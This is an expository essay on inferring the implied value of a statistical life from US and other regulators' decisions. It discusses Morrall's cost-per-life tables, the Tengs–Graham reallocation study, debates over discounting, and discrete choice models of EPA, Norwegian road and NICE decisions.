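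Morrall attributed much of this contrast to the law. Safety statutes generally require rules that are "reasonable" or "practicable", while many health statutes require something close to absolute protection. OSHA's record fits this explanation, since its most expensive safety rule cost less per life saved than its cheapest cancer rule.

Central review may also have reduced the variation in cost per life saved. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to issue new rules only if the potential benefits exceeded the costs, as far as the statutes allowed. Morrall found that the variance in cost per life saved among final rules afterwards was a third of what it had been. A good part of that fall is due to one very expensive rule from 1979, the ban on DES. Without it, the variance after 1981 is about 60% of the earlier figure. In 1992 OMB published its own "league table" with the budget, ranking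 50 regulations by cost per life saved.

### Reallocating the money

Morrall counted a life saved at 30 the same as a life saved at 80. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) counted years of life instead. It gathered published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, including medical treatments and precautions people take privately as well as regulations. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year. The overall median was $42,000.

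| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2.8 million |

In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham asked how many more people the United States could save by spending the same money differently. They used the 185 measures for which they had national figures. For each one, they asked experts what share of the people who could benefit had received it by 1992, then multiplied its full cost and benefit by that share. Tengs described the results in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. Tengs and Graham then calculated the effect of spending the same amount on the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the money ran out. This would have saved 1.23 million life-years, and they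 put the gain at 60,200 additional lives a year.

Screening all black newborns for sickle cell anaemia would cost about $227,000 a year and save 961 life-years, or $236 per life-year. Hospitals were screening 80% of them, and screening the rest would cost about $45,000 and save another 192 life-years. Tengs compared this with controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade. Moving $45,000 from these controls to screening would pay for the remaining newborns and make almost no difference to anyone near the plants.

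Tengs and Graham also calculated that the country could save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion a year less. This saving can exceed the $21.4 billion the country was spending only because some measures, such as doctors' advice to pregnant smokers, save more money than they cost.

Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder" and used the result to argue for regulatory reform. In 2001 he became head of the OMB office that reviews federal regulations. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who had opposed his nomination, pointed out in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that most of the 60,200 lives had little to do with regulators. More than half of the gain came from medicine and about 5% from toxin control. Moving money within the EPA's programmes produced less than 2% of it. Tengs agreed that the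 two studies did not analyse what the regulatory system produces, and called it a misrepresentation to say they did.

When Tengs ran the exercise on 139 government regulations alone, the same $4.11 billion could save 211,000 life-years instead of 94,000. The gain is proportionally large, but it is less than a fifth of the gain from all 185 measures. The 60,200 lives mostly reflect the separate decisions of doctors, patients, insurers and safety officials, with nobody in a position to move money between them. This may not matter if the figure is used as evidence of waste, but it weakens the figure as evidence of what "society" values because, as described earlier, no one chooser faced the whole list.

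### How discounting changed the arsenic rule

Heinzerling's best-known criticism of Morrall concerns his use of discounting. *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (Heinzerling, 1998) compared Morrall's figures with the agencies' own and found that his costs per life saved were always higher, sometimes a thousand times higher. Most of the difference came from his lower estimates of risk and from discounting. Without those adjustments, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life saved.

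Her example is OSHA's rule on workplace arsenic. Morrall estimated that it would save 11.7 lives a year, but arsenic causes cancers that kill people decades after they breathe it in. Discounting at 10% reduced the 11.7 lives to about 0.35, a factor of 33. If all the deaths came at the same time, this would correspond to a delay of about 37 years:

11.7 ÷ 1.1³⁷ = 11.7 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.35.

Since Morrall's cost per discounted life was $92.5 million, the rule must have cost about 0.35 × $92.5 million, or $32 million a year. Dividing $32 million by the full 11.7 lives gives $2.8 million per life. The same calculation with other discount rates gives these approximate results:

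| Discount rate | Lives counted per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7 | $2.8 million |
| 3% | 3.9 | $8 million |
| 5% | 1.9 | $17 million |
| 10% | 0.35 | $92.5 million |

In every row, the factories spend the same money and the same workers avoid cancer. Discounting has little effect on accident rules, because a better steering column starts saving people as soon as they drive the car. It therefore widens the gap between accident rules and cancer rules. Morrall's median cost per life saved was 75 times as high for cancer rules as for accident rules. If the typical cancer rule had the same delay as the arsenic rule, discounting would account for a factor of about 34, and the remaining gap would be only about twofold.

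Morrall anticipated the objection and thought his position was "impeccable". He argued that if an analyst discounts costs but not lives, a rule that saves 100 people a decade from now is better than an equally expensive rule that saves 99 people today, and a rule that saves lives indefinitely would be worth any immediate cost.

Tengs defended discounting with a similar argument, known as the Keeler–Cretin paradox. Suppose that $1 million can save one life this year. Invested at 5%, it becomes $1.05 million, which can save 1.05 lives next year. If next year's lives count as much as this year's, it is better to wait. The same reasoning applies every year, so the money stays invested and nobody is ever saved.

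Heinzerling replied that the cost of saving a life may rise over time, which would remove the advantage of waiting. She also argued that many environmental measures cannot wait. The arsenic rule is an example, because a factory cannot go back in 30 years and protect the workers who are breathing arsenic now. She also doubted that any real official would keep life-saving money in the bank forever because of a calculation.

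These replies weaken the paradox as a guide to any particular rule, but they do not answer Morrall's comparison of 100 later lives with 99 earlier ones. Heinzerling's counterexamples are just as hard for her opponents to answer. At the 5% discount rate Tengs and Graham used, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as saving less than a quarter of a life, and a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today. She doubted that most people would accept this, since parents, for example, care about their children's futures at least as much as their own present.

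Donohue (1999), in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, took a position between Morrall's and Heinzerling's. By his count, Morrall judged 22 of the 44 rules not worth their cost. Heinzerling's other criticisms, including those of the agencies' estimates and of the inclusion of rules that never took effect, reduced the number to 11. She got it down to two only by refusing to discount. Donohue thought she would have had a strong case if she had argued that 10% was too high and proposed a lower, positive rate. Viscusi also favours discounting, and thinks analysts should use the same rate for future generations as for the present one.

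To infer what an agency valued, however, the analyst needs to know how the agency itself weighed future lives, not which discount rate is right. Morrall acknowledged that discounting benefits went against some agencies' policies. If OSHA counted all 11.7 lives in full and accepted a cost of $32 million a year, it was willing to pay at least $2.8 million per life. The $92.5 million figure comes from discounting future lives at 10%, so treating it as OSHA's implied value attributes Morrall's rate to officials who may never have used it.

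### Rules that never took effect

A rule that an agency rejected as too expensive is evidence that the agency had a limit on cost. Heinzerling complained that Morrall's readers took such rules as examples of wasteful regulation. Morrall's table supports her on this point. Thirteen of its 44 rules cost more than $100 million per life saved. Agencies had rejected eight of these, and only the DES ban was in force. The other four, including the three most expensive at $3.5 billion and above, were proposals awaiting a final decision.

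Tengs and Graham's reallocation has a more serious version of this problem. The 185 measures included 90 that would have been the EPA's responsibility, and Heinzerling found that the agency had implemented only 11 of them. It had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, which also included 21 bans on asbestos products that a court had overturned. If nobody was spending money on these measures, there was no money to move elsewhere.

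Tengs replied that she and Graham had assumed no implementation at all for only 20 of the 185 measures. She said the experts they consulted had indicated that controls the EPA had never required, or even considered, might still have been partly in place. Tengs and Graham therefore treated at least 59 measures as partly or fully implemented although the EPA never implemented them. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would voluntarily pay for controls this expensive when most of the benefit goes to other people. Some firms may have had other reasons to install them, but Tengs and Graham did not publish their implementation figures for each measure, and Heinzerling says they did not answer her requests for them. They were plainly wrong to count the EPA's asbestos ban as fully implemented.

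These errors also weaken another of Tengs's findings, which bears more directly on values. She reported no relationship between a measure's cost-effectiveness and whether anyone had implemented it, both for all 185 measures and for the 139 regulations, which would suggest that officials ignored cost per life saved. But wrongly counting expensive, rejected measures as implemented would hide such a relationship, and Morrall found a strong one. All eight of his rejected rules cost more per life saved than any of his 26 final rules.

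The most extreme figure in the 1995 study, $99 billion per life-year for controlling chloroform from paper mills, has a similar origin. Graham later wrote that an EPA standard "imposes" this cost, but the EPA had never proposed such a standard.

Heinzerling also found that some measures appeared more than once, with very different costs. The 1995 list had two entries for controlling arsenic emissions at glass plants, at $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year, and two for banning a type of foam insulation, at $11,000 and $220,000. In the list of 185, one control on phosphorus plants appeared five times. If Tengs and Graham treated such entries as separate measures, some of their calculated savings could have come from moving money between different analysts' estimates for the same measure. Heinzerling could not tell whether they had. The duplicates do show that two analysts' estimates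 for the same measure can differ twentyfold, even before the comparison involves anyone's values.

The 90 measures also don't represent environmental law in general. Fifty came under the old version of a Clean Air Act section that Congress rewrote in 1990, and 31 were asbestos bans under a provision that the EPA had stopped using for bans, so a critique of environmental regulation based on them was already a decade out of date in 2002.

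### Benefits that the comparisons leave out

Morrall subtracted the side benefits for which he had figures, as the bounding rule requires. But most of the rules at the bottom of his table deal with toxic substances, and Heinzerling says that cancer is often the only effect of these substances that agencies can quantify. The same chemicals can also damage the lungs, the nervous system or fertility, and they can harm wildlife. When nobody has estimated these effects, the calculation values them at zero.

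The omission makes toxic-substance rules look worse than they are, though it is hard to say by how much. The arsenic rule costs $32 million a year in total. With the 10% discount rate, side benefits would have to offset about $30 million of that to bring its cost per life saved down to $5 million. Benefits that large would mean the rule mainly did something other than prevent fatal cancer. Without discounting, the rule costs less than $5 million per life saved even without side benefits.

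Heinzerling also objected to counting life-years, because it gives less weight to saving older people, and cancer is mostly a disease of old age. Tengs and Graham count life-years and also discount them, so the two adjustments compound. Heinzerling gives the example of a 35-year-old who would live to 77 if saved. Tengs and Graham would discount each of those 42 years separately, so the last one counts as about an eighth of a year and all 42 together count as about 17.

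The choice between lives and life-years makes little difference to the order of the list. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981), an earlier comparison of 57 policy choices, calculated both measures. It estimated that people who die in car accidents lose 41 years of life on average and people who die of cancer lose 16. Among the 44 choices with a positive cost, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Counting life-years widened the gap between car safety and cancer prevention by a factor of about 2.5, which is small compared with the existing differences in cost per life saved.

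### How much of the spread remains

The highest cost per life saved in Morrall's table is 720,000 times the lowest. Among the 26 rules that agencies issued, the ratio is about 1,300. It falls to about 900 without the DES ban, which federal law may have required regardless of cost.

The choice of discount rate and risk estimates makes the largest remaining difference. On the agencies' own estimates, nearly every rule cost less than $5 million per life, or at most about 50 times Morrall's figure for steering columns. A 3% discount rate would triple the cost of a rule with a 37-year delay, raising a rule at just under $5 million to nearly $15 million, about 150 times the figure for steering columns. These rough figures suggest that rules in force differed in average cost per life by a factor of around a hundred, not hundreds of thousands.

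Graham and Vaupel found a similar pattern without making Morrall's adjustments. They used 35 studies of life-saving programmes to calculate the additional cost of each additional life saved by moving from one policy to another. The median was $64,000 for NHTSA's options and $12.1 million for OSHA's, a ratio of about 190. Their estimate for an OSHA arsenic standard was $5 million per life saved, far below Morrall's $92.5 million. But many of the 57 choices they analysed were options under study rather than decisions, and they warned that the studies varied in quality.

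Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, extended his comparison to 76 rules that the government issued between 1967 and 2001. Because he counted only issued rules, the objection about rejected ones no longer applies. He still found that cost-effectiveness varied widely, with rules against accidents and heart disease more cost-effective than rules against cancer. His critics by then included Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), who wrote *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement*. He replied that most of the critics' specific criticisms rested on misrepresentations and mistakes.

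Morrall's 1986 figures are all average costs, which can hide large differences in marginal cost. He gave the example of OSHA's proposed rule on explosive grain dust. Most of the lives it would save were at large export elevators, but most of the cost would fall on small country elevators. The rule averaged $2.8 million per life saved, but it would cost less than that per life at large elevators, and extending it to small ones would cost more.

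Graham and Vaupel's method gives marginal costs for a few substances. Limiting workers' exposure to acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, to 2 parts per million cost $3.5 million per life saved. Going from 2 parts to 1 cost $28.8 million for each additional life, and going from 1 part to 0.2 cost $169.2 million. An agency that stopped at 2 parts per million would reveal that it valued a life at between $3.5 million and $28.8 million. Similarly, requiring smoke detectors in sleeping rooms cost $40,000 per life, but extending the requirement to every room cost more than $1 million.

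A low average cost, like that of steering columns, does not show whether the agency ignored other cheap opportunities. Without such evidence, Morrall's table does not even prove that the government was inconsistent. The most expensive final rule cost $132 million per life saved and the cheapest rejected one cost $142 million, so a single official who valued every life at $137 million would have made all 34 decisions in the table. This official is hypothetical, and the figure is far above what workers' choices imply. But proving a contradiction would require a case in which an agency refused a cheap measure, and the table includes none. Morrall worked from rules published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, which does not record cheap measures that agencies never proposed.

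Tengs did find cheap measures that had not been fully adopted. Besides the missing sickle cell tests, she mentions an OSHA standard for work at power stations, at $59,000 per life-year, that the agency had considered but not implemented. Comparing it with an EPA rule on benzene waste, at $19 million per life-year, suggests the inconsistency that Morrall's table lacks, although different agencies made the two decisions under different statutes. Tengs and Graham also recorded the situation in 1992, so they would have counted a rule that OSHA was still preparing as one it had turned down.

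Part of the remaining spread reflects uncertainty about the facts. Graham and Vaupel found seven estimates of the cost of requiring air bags, ranging from nothing to $408,000 per life saved. In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, Sunstein (2002) concluded that the EPA's proposed limit on arsenic in drinking water could, on reasonable assumptions, save from 0 to 112 lives.

Greater concern for people who face high risks is a less plausible explanation for the spread. The arsenic rule protected workers with a yearly risk of 1.8 in 1,000, while the DES ban protected consumers with a risk of 3.1 in 10 million. The workers' risk was nearly 6,000 times the consumers', yet these two rules cost the most per life saved of any in force.

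More recent work has focused on the cost per life saved above which a rule causes more deaths than it prevents. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) argues that complying with a rule lowers people's incomes, and that people with lower incomes spend less on their own health and safety. The Mercatus Center, which published the paper, gives the cutoff as $99.3 million per life saved. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1984 and 2017, so the cutoff would be somewhat above $40 million in the 1984 dollars Morrall used. On his figures, five of the 26 final rules exceed it, so even an official who cared only about saving lives should have rejected them. On the agencies' undiscounted figures, almost none of the rules come close to the cutoff.

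Cost-effectiveness also varies widely outside American regulation. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* reports very large differences among health interventions, and similar ones among social policies, educational programmes and measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Some ways of helping people work much better than others, so a list of available measures would show a wide spread even if nobody had chosen among them.

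### Decisions that would come out the same

Graham and Vaupel asked how often the value assigned to a life changed the recommended policy. At the time, one economist's low estimate of that value was $170,000 and another's upper bound was $3 million. Of their 57 choices, 34 cost less than $170,000 per life saved, so they were worth adopting at any value in that range. Thirteen of these had no net cost because their other benefits covered their costs. Another 12 cost more than $3 million per life saved, so they were not worth adopting at any value in the range. The recommendation depended on which value the analyst chose for only the remaining 11.

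Graham and Vaupel were encouraged that analysts could give useful advice in about four-fifths of cases without agreeing on the value of a life. But decisions in those cases would fit any value in the range considered, so we can't infer from them which of those values a society holds.

Morrall's table shows a similar pattern. He cites 16 studies of what people will pay to reduce their own risk, with estimates from $400,000 to $9.7 million per life. Of the 26 final rules, six cost less than that range per life saved, ten fall within it, and ten cost more. All eight rejected rules cost far more, so any official who valued a life within that range would have rejected them.

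The ten final rules above the range are more informative, but they may not show how much agencies valued a life. Nine cover workplace or environmental carcinogens, and the tenth is the DES ban. An agency could have issued them because it valued these lives very highly, because a statute left it little choice, or because it did not discount future deaths and expected more of them than Morrall did. The last possibility changes the conclusion for the arsenic rule. If the rule cost $92.5 million per life saved, issuing it seems to imply a value about ten times the highest estimate Morrall cites. If it cost $2.8 million, issuing it implies only that a life was valued at that much or more, and this lower bound is within the range of ordinary estimates.

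## Statistical models of regulators' decisions

The tables of average cost in the previous section mostly list what agencies did, so they mostly give lower bounds on what agencies were willing to spend to save a life. A *discrete choice model* also uses the options that agencies turned down. This statistical model estimates how features of the options, such as cost and lives saved, change the probability that a decision-maker chooses each one. With enough decisions by one agency, an analyst can estimate the dollar value per life saved that best fits those decisions, even if no official ever wrote one down.

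The approach grew out of a graduate student's thesis at Berkeley. In 1965, according to Econlib, the student asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help with data on where the California highway department had put its freeways. Economists had good tools for studying choices of quantity, such as how much sugar to buy, but not for choices between separate options, such as one route or another. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1975) developed a way to infer from an organisation's decisions a rule that it behaves as if it followed, whatever its officials actually discuss. McFadden (1976) used the evidence from California to test what form of cost-benefit calculation fitted the routes, how much weight highway officials gave to indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced them.

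Suppose that a highway agency has to choose between two routes. The northern one costs $50 million and destroys 100 homes, and the southern one costs $60 million and destroys 20. The analyst gives each route a score,

score = b × (cost in $ millions) + h × (homes destroyed) + u,

where b and h are weights and u stands for everything the analyst cannot observe. The agency picks the route with the higher score. Since the analyst does not know u, the model gives only probabilities, and the analyst looks for the weights that make the agency's whole record of choices as likely as possible. If these turn out to be b = –0.1 and h = –0.02, the southern route scores 0.6 more than the northern one before u comes in. On a common assumption about u, the agency then picks the southern route with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^–0.6), or about 65%. The ratio of the weights, 0.02 ÷ 0.1, means that the agency treats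 one home as equivalent to $200,000.

This calculation requires data on the rejected route. An analyst who knew only about the chosen route could see that the agency spent $60 million and destroyed 20 homes, but not that it paid an extra $10 million to spare 80 others, or $125,000 per home.

### The asbestos ban

In 1985 the EPA announced that it intended to ban asbestos in 39 products under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires it to weigh costs against benefits. It later banned 27 of the products. For 31 of the 39, it had estimated both the cost of a ban and the number of cancer cases a ban would prevent.

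Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, used these estimates to model the decisions. In their model, the EPA bans a product when

aM + bC + u > 0,

where M is the number of cancer cases avoided, C is the cost in millions of dollars, and u covers everything else, such as political pressure. The weight a is positive and b is negative. If u is zero, the EPA is indifferent when aM = –bC, which means that the cost per case, C/M, equals –a/b. This is the *threshold value*, the cost per life saved above which a decision-maker becomes more likely to reject a measure than to adopt it, other things equal. Van Houtven and Cropper estimated a at 4.85 and b at –0.099, so the threshold is about $49 million per cancer case in 1989 dollars. The 95% confidence interval runs from $37 million to $61 million.

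These are some of the products, in order of cost per case:

| Product | Cancer cases avoided | Cost of ban ($ millions) | Cost per case ($ millions) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement drum brake linings | 136 | 13.9 | 0.1 | Banned |
| Roof coatings | 1.9 | 75.6 | 39.5 | Banned |
| Sheet gaskets | 2.0 | 85.7 | 42.9 | Banned |
| Packing | 0.01 | 0.5 | 43.0 | Allowed |
| Asbestos-cement pipe | 4.0 | 178.5 | 44.6 | Banned |
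| Reinforced plastics | 0.7 | 40.6 | 61.8 | Allowed |
| Asbestos-cement shingles | 0.4 | 31.7 | 77.0 | Banned |
| High-grade electrical paper | 0.5 | 58.8 | 115.1 | Allowed |
| Automatic transmission components | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 500.0 | Banned |
| Diaphragms | 0.2 | 2,314.8 | 10,816.6 | Allowed |

The $49 million threshold cannbe calculated from the bans alone. The 21 banned products with complete data cost about $530 million in total and would have prevented about 201 cancers, an average of $2.6 million per cancer. Brake linings account for most of the cancers and very little of the cost. The ban on transmission components had the highest cost per cancer, at $500 million. Van Houtven and Cropper observe that OMB, which ranks rules by average cost, could make the asbestos rule look bad by singling out that one product. They consider the threshold a more accurate description, and the table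 supports them. The transmission ban cost only $200,000 in total, and its cost per cancer is so high because it would have prevented almost no cancers.

The model correctly predicts 27 of the 31 decisions (87%). Guessing that the EPA would ban everything would get 21 right (68%), and a strict cutoff of $5 million per case, roughly the value that wage studies gave at the time, would get 22 right. The evidence that the EPA was willing to pay far more than $5 million is therefore fairly good. The evidence for $49 million in particular is weaker, because it depends mostly on the seven products that cost between $39 million and $78 million per case. The EPA banned four of those and allowed three.

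Unlike Morrall's table, the record also contains a real contradiction between decisions by the same agency. The EPA banned shingles at $77 million per case but allowed packing at $43 million. No fixed value per case can produce both decisions, so the model assigns the discrepancy to u without explaining it. A packing ban might have had some drawback that the cost estimate missed, or officials may not have cared about a product responsible for a hundredth of a cancer case.

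Van Houtven and Cropper also asked whether the EPA treated workers differently from everyone else. They split M into cancers from exposure at work and other cancers, and gave each its own weight. The implied values per case were $71 million for workers (confidence interval $13 million to $129 million) and $34 million for others ($7 million to $62 million). Products that endangered many workers also tended to endanger many other people, so the data can hardly separate the two effects. Neither weight was statistically significant on its own, and the split model predicted no more decisions correctly than the simple one.

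### Whose value was $49 million?

The EPA's estimates of cancer cases had known faults, each of which makes the true cost of preventing a cancer higher than the official figures indicate. The agency discounted the costs of the ban but not the cancers, although asbestos takes decades to cause cancer. It assumed that whatever replaced asbestos would be harmless. Many people believe its method of estimating risk produces the highest plausible figure rather than the most likely one. Van Houtven and Cropper calculate that if all the cancers came ten years later and the analyst discounted them at 3%, the threshold would rise to $65 million, or to about $159 million with a delay of 40 years.

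These corrections bear on whether the ban was a good idea, but they change what we should infer about the EPA's values only if its officials believed them. Van Houtven and Cropper used the official figures to capture what the agency knew when it decided. If officials accepted those figures, $49 million is the right estimate of their threshold, even if the figures were wrong. If they privately thought the risks were exaggerated and went ahead anyway, they valued preventing a case at more than that.

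The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. It held that the EPA had ignored when lives would be saved and the dangers of substitutes, and had given too little weight to cost. The agency's threshold therefore did not determine the outcome once another branch of government reviewed the ban. The judges objected to how the EPA had justified the ban and did not decide what a life is worth, so it would be absurd to treat the government as a single chooser and conclude that it refused to prevent cancers from brake linings at $100,000 each.

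There is also little reason to think that the public shared the EPA's value, which is about ten times the $5 million from wage studies. Workers in those studies chose their jobs, while people often encounter asbestos without knowing it, but Van Houtven and Cropper find it hard to imagine that this difference is worth $44 million. The survey that Gillette and Hopkins cited reached only $7 million, even for remote risks that others impose. If the EPA did value workers' lives more highly than other people's, the argument about voluntary risk would predict the opposite. Van Houtven and Cropper suggest that the reason is political, because cancer deaths among workers are easier to trace to a particular source, so a regulator who fails to act is more likely to be blamed.

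The $49 million figure is best read as a description of how one agency's officials behaved in one rulemaking. Even that is an inference from the pattern of decisions. In an article for Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute, Van Houtven and Cropper stress that they had no access to the agency's deliberations.

### Pesticides

The second part of Van Houtven and Cropper's study covers 245 decisions between 1975 and 1989 on whether to ban a cancer-causing pesticide on a particular food crop. The EPA banned 96 of these uses. The statute again required it to balance costs and benefits, but these bans could also prevent miscarriages and protect fish. Dividing the cost of a ban by the number of cancers prevented would therefore overstate the value the EPA placed on preventing one, so the model weights these other harms separately.

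The implied value of preventing a cancer among the workers who apply pesticides was about $52 million. This is close to the asbestos figure, but the estimate is too imprecise for the agreement to mean much. Its standard error is $30 million, so the data fit values from zero to over $110 million. The estimate also depends on a guess about the number of applicators. The EPA's documents often gave only the risk to each one, so Van Houtven and Cropper assumed 10,000 for every pesticide and crop. Assuming 20,000 would have doubled the number of cancers each ban appeared to prevent and halved the implied value to $26 million.

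For people who eat food with pesticide residues, the implied value was always below $100,000 per case. The value for farm workers was 500 times as high, but this probably does not mean that the EPA cared 500 times as much about them. The median applicator faced a far higher lifetime risk, 1 in 1,000 compared with 1 in 100 million for consumers, and officials may reasonably have given priority to the people in most danger. Van Houtven and Cropper also suspect that officials did not believe the dietary estimates. According to the EPA's figures, macadamia nuts sprayed with the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancers a year, and almonds another 200. Those figures assumed that residues stayed on the nuts at the legal maximum, although most had disappeared by the time anyone ate them. If officials mentally divided such figures by a thousand, the model would make it appear that they placed almost no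 value on consumers' lives.

Van Houtven and Cropper also tested a rule that would fit the language of environmental law better. Under this rule, the EPA bans any pesticide that exposes someone to more than an acceptable level of risk, and weighs costs against benefits only below that level. The test statistic was 7.80, and preferring this rule at the usual standard of significance required 7.82. They kept the simpler model, but the data came very close to favouring one that describes a regulator with quite different principles.

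### A court ruling that changed the trade-off

The third set of decisions concerns toxic air pollutants, such as benzene and arsenic, from 40 kinds of source. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to set these standards with "an ample margin of safety" for public health, without considering costs. Officials could usually choose among several degrees of control, so the model gives each option a score and assumes that they chose the highest-scoring one.

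Costs influenced the decisions anyway. Across all 40 sources, the implied value was $153 million per cancer case, but this average combines decisions made before and after a 1987 court ruling. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for taking costs into account, and a federal appeals court agreed in the *Vinyl Chloride* decision. The court told the agency to consider costs only after it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. When Van Houtven and Cropper let the weight on cost change in 1987, the implied value was $16 million before the ruling and $194 million after it.

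A third version of the model follows the ruling more closely by allowing the weight on cost to change only where the most exposed person, typically someone living next to the plant, faced a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000. It predicts 91% of the choices and gives a value of about $15 million before 1987, and the same value afterwards for sources below that level of risk. For sources above that level, the weight on cost after 1987 was not significantly different from zero. An article by the same researchers for Resources for the Future describes the threshold for these sources as infinite and says that the EPA always regulated them, but their table shows that in 1989 the EPA left several sources of radioactive emissions without further controls although the risks were between 1.5 and 3 in 10,000.

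The value of a life implied by the EPA's decisions rose twelvefold in 1987. Van Houtven and Cropper tested whether the change came a few years earlier or later and could reject both, so the court's ruling was probably the cause. Nothing suggests that officials or the public had come to value life more, but an observer who didn't know about the lawsuit might have concluded that the EPA had.

The early air-pollution decisions do little to establish that the EPA was stricter about asbestos, even though the estimates are $15 million per case for those decisions and $49 million for asbestos. Van Houtven and Cropper call the difference surprising, because the law on asbestos required the EPA to consider costs and the law on air pollution forbade it. Their table lists ten air-pollution decisions from before 1987. The most expensive control that the EPA adopted, for vinyl chloride, cost about $14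 million per case, and the cheapest that it refused, for lead plants, cost about $70 million. Under the bounding rule, any value between those two figures, including $49 million, would produce all ten decisions. The model's confidence interval, from $11 million to $19 million, is much narrower because the model assumes a particular distribution for u. The claim that the EPA was stricter about asbestos therefore depends heavily on its 1989 refusal to control surface uranium mines, at $36 million per case, which would lower the top of the range if the EPA's value had stayed the same.

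The later decisions contradict each other much more than those on shingles and packing. In 1990 the EPA required controls on benzene waste that cost $98 million a year and prevented 0.55 cancers a year, or about $179 million per case. In 1989 it had chosen a moderate standard for underground uranium mines over a stricter one that would have prevented another 0.15 cancers for an extra $400,000, or $2.7 million per case. The agency made both decisions under the same section of the law. The court's ruling can explain the benzene decision, since the waste exposed the people nearest to it to a risk of 2 in 1,000, but not why the agency declined such a cheap improvement at the mines.

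### Hazardous waste and politics

These estimates depend on which influences the model includes. If politicians press hardest for action where many people are at risk, leaving political pressure out of the model will make lives saved appear more influential than they were, and the implied value will be too high. Cropper and other colleagues had tested this earlier for pesticides by adding the comments that environmental groups and growers submitted. Including the comments improved the predictions but did not change the implied value of avoiding a cancer case among applicators.

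*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) had a different result for the Superfund programme, under which the EPA cleans up hazardous waste sites. It studied 130 sites and found that the agency's target risk level depended largely on political variables and on biases in how officials perceived risk. The biases resembled anchoring (staying too close to an initial figure) and the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind), both of which psychologists had found in individuals. Political factors also affected how much the agency spent per cancer case averted, especially in the least efficient clean-ups.

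Officials did not distinguish between risks to people living near a site and risks to people who might live there one day, which makes any implied value hard to interpret. If a clean-up costs $20 million and the EPA expects it to prevent two cancers, the implied value is at least $10 million per case. But if nobody lives on the site now or later, the agency has spent $20 million and prevented no cancers. Its decision may reflect a wish to make land fit for any use, or a failure to ask who was at risk.

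Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied how the EPA weighed cost against the permanence of the clean-up at over 100 Superfund sites. Incinerating contaminated soil removes the problem for good, while covering it leaves it in place. The agency preferred permanent solutions, but not at any price. At larger sites it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million more to incinerate. They found little sign that the income or other social characteristics of the neighbourhood affected this trade-off. The two studies are compatible, since one explains how much risk the agency left behind and the other explains which technology it used. But the values an analyst infers depend on which decision is modelled and which factors are included. An analyst who left out permanence, for example, would count the extra $40 million as money spent on preventing cancer.

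More recent work on McFadden's original subject includes politics in the model. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) studied the high-speed railway that Californians approved by referendum in 2008. Voters gave more support where the line's projected economic gains were larger. By comparing the proposed network with alternative designs, the researchers inferred that its planners had a strong preference for political support. The value they recovered from this public decision is mainly the planners' concern with winning votes.

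### Roads in Norway

The weights in a discrete choice model always produce an implied value, even when the model explains very little. *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities* (Fridstrøm and Elvik, 1997) illustrates this. Regional road officials in Norway had ranked competing projects within each county by priority. A ranking contains more information than a single choice because it shows which project the officials would have chosen next if the top one had been unavailable, and so on down the list.

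Fridstrøm and Elvik had data on each project's estimated cost and benefit, along with many other characteristics. Cost and benefit were both statistically significant but had only a marginal effect on the rankings. Officials gave more weight to cost than to benefit and preferred small projects to large ones with the same ratio of benefit to cost. Even with the other characteristics included, the models explained only a small share of the priorities.

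If costs and benefits barely affect how officials rank roads, the officials were mostly deciding on some other basis. Dividing one weight by the other still gives an amount they would pay for a unit of benefit, but that ratio describes a minor influence on their decisions. Readers should therefore check how much better the model predicts decisions than a simple guess. For asbestos, the model raised the share of correct predictions from 68% to 87%. In the Norwegian case, costs and benefits had little effect on the rankings.

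### Treatments for the English health service

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should provide. Its decisions are unusually well suited to this kind of study because it publishes its reasons and has stated its own threshold. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year of full health as one and a year of poor health as less. For most of its history, NICE said that a treatment was normally acceptable if it cost less than £20,000 per QALY and needed an increasingly strong case above £30,000. It raised this range in April 2026, after the decisions considered here.

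Devlin and Parkin (2003), in *Does NICE have a cost effectiveness threshold*, examined the first 39 technologies for which NICE issued guidance. They could model 33 decisions, of which seven were rejections. When they listed these by cost per QALY, they found no cutoff. NICE had rejected one treatment that cost about £1,000 per QALY and accepted others that cost more than £30,000. A model based on cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted all the acceptances but only two of the seven rejections. The model improved when they added the uncertainty of the estimate, the number of people with the disease, and whether patients had any other treatment. In that version, the cost at which acceptance and rejection became equally likely was £35,000 to £40,000 per QALY. These results are tentative, as Devlin and Parkin acknowledged, because the model had four explanatory variables and the data included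 only seven rejections.

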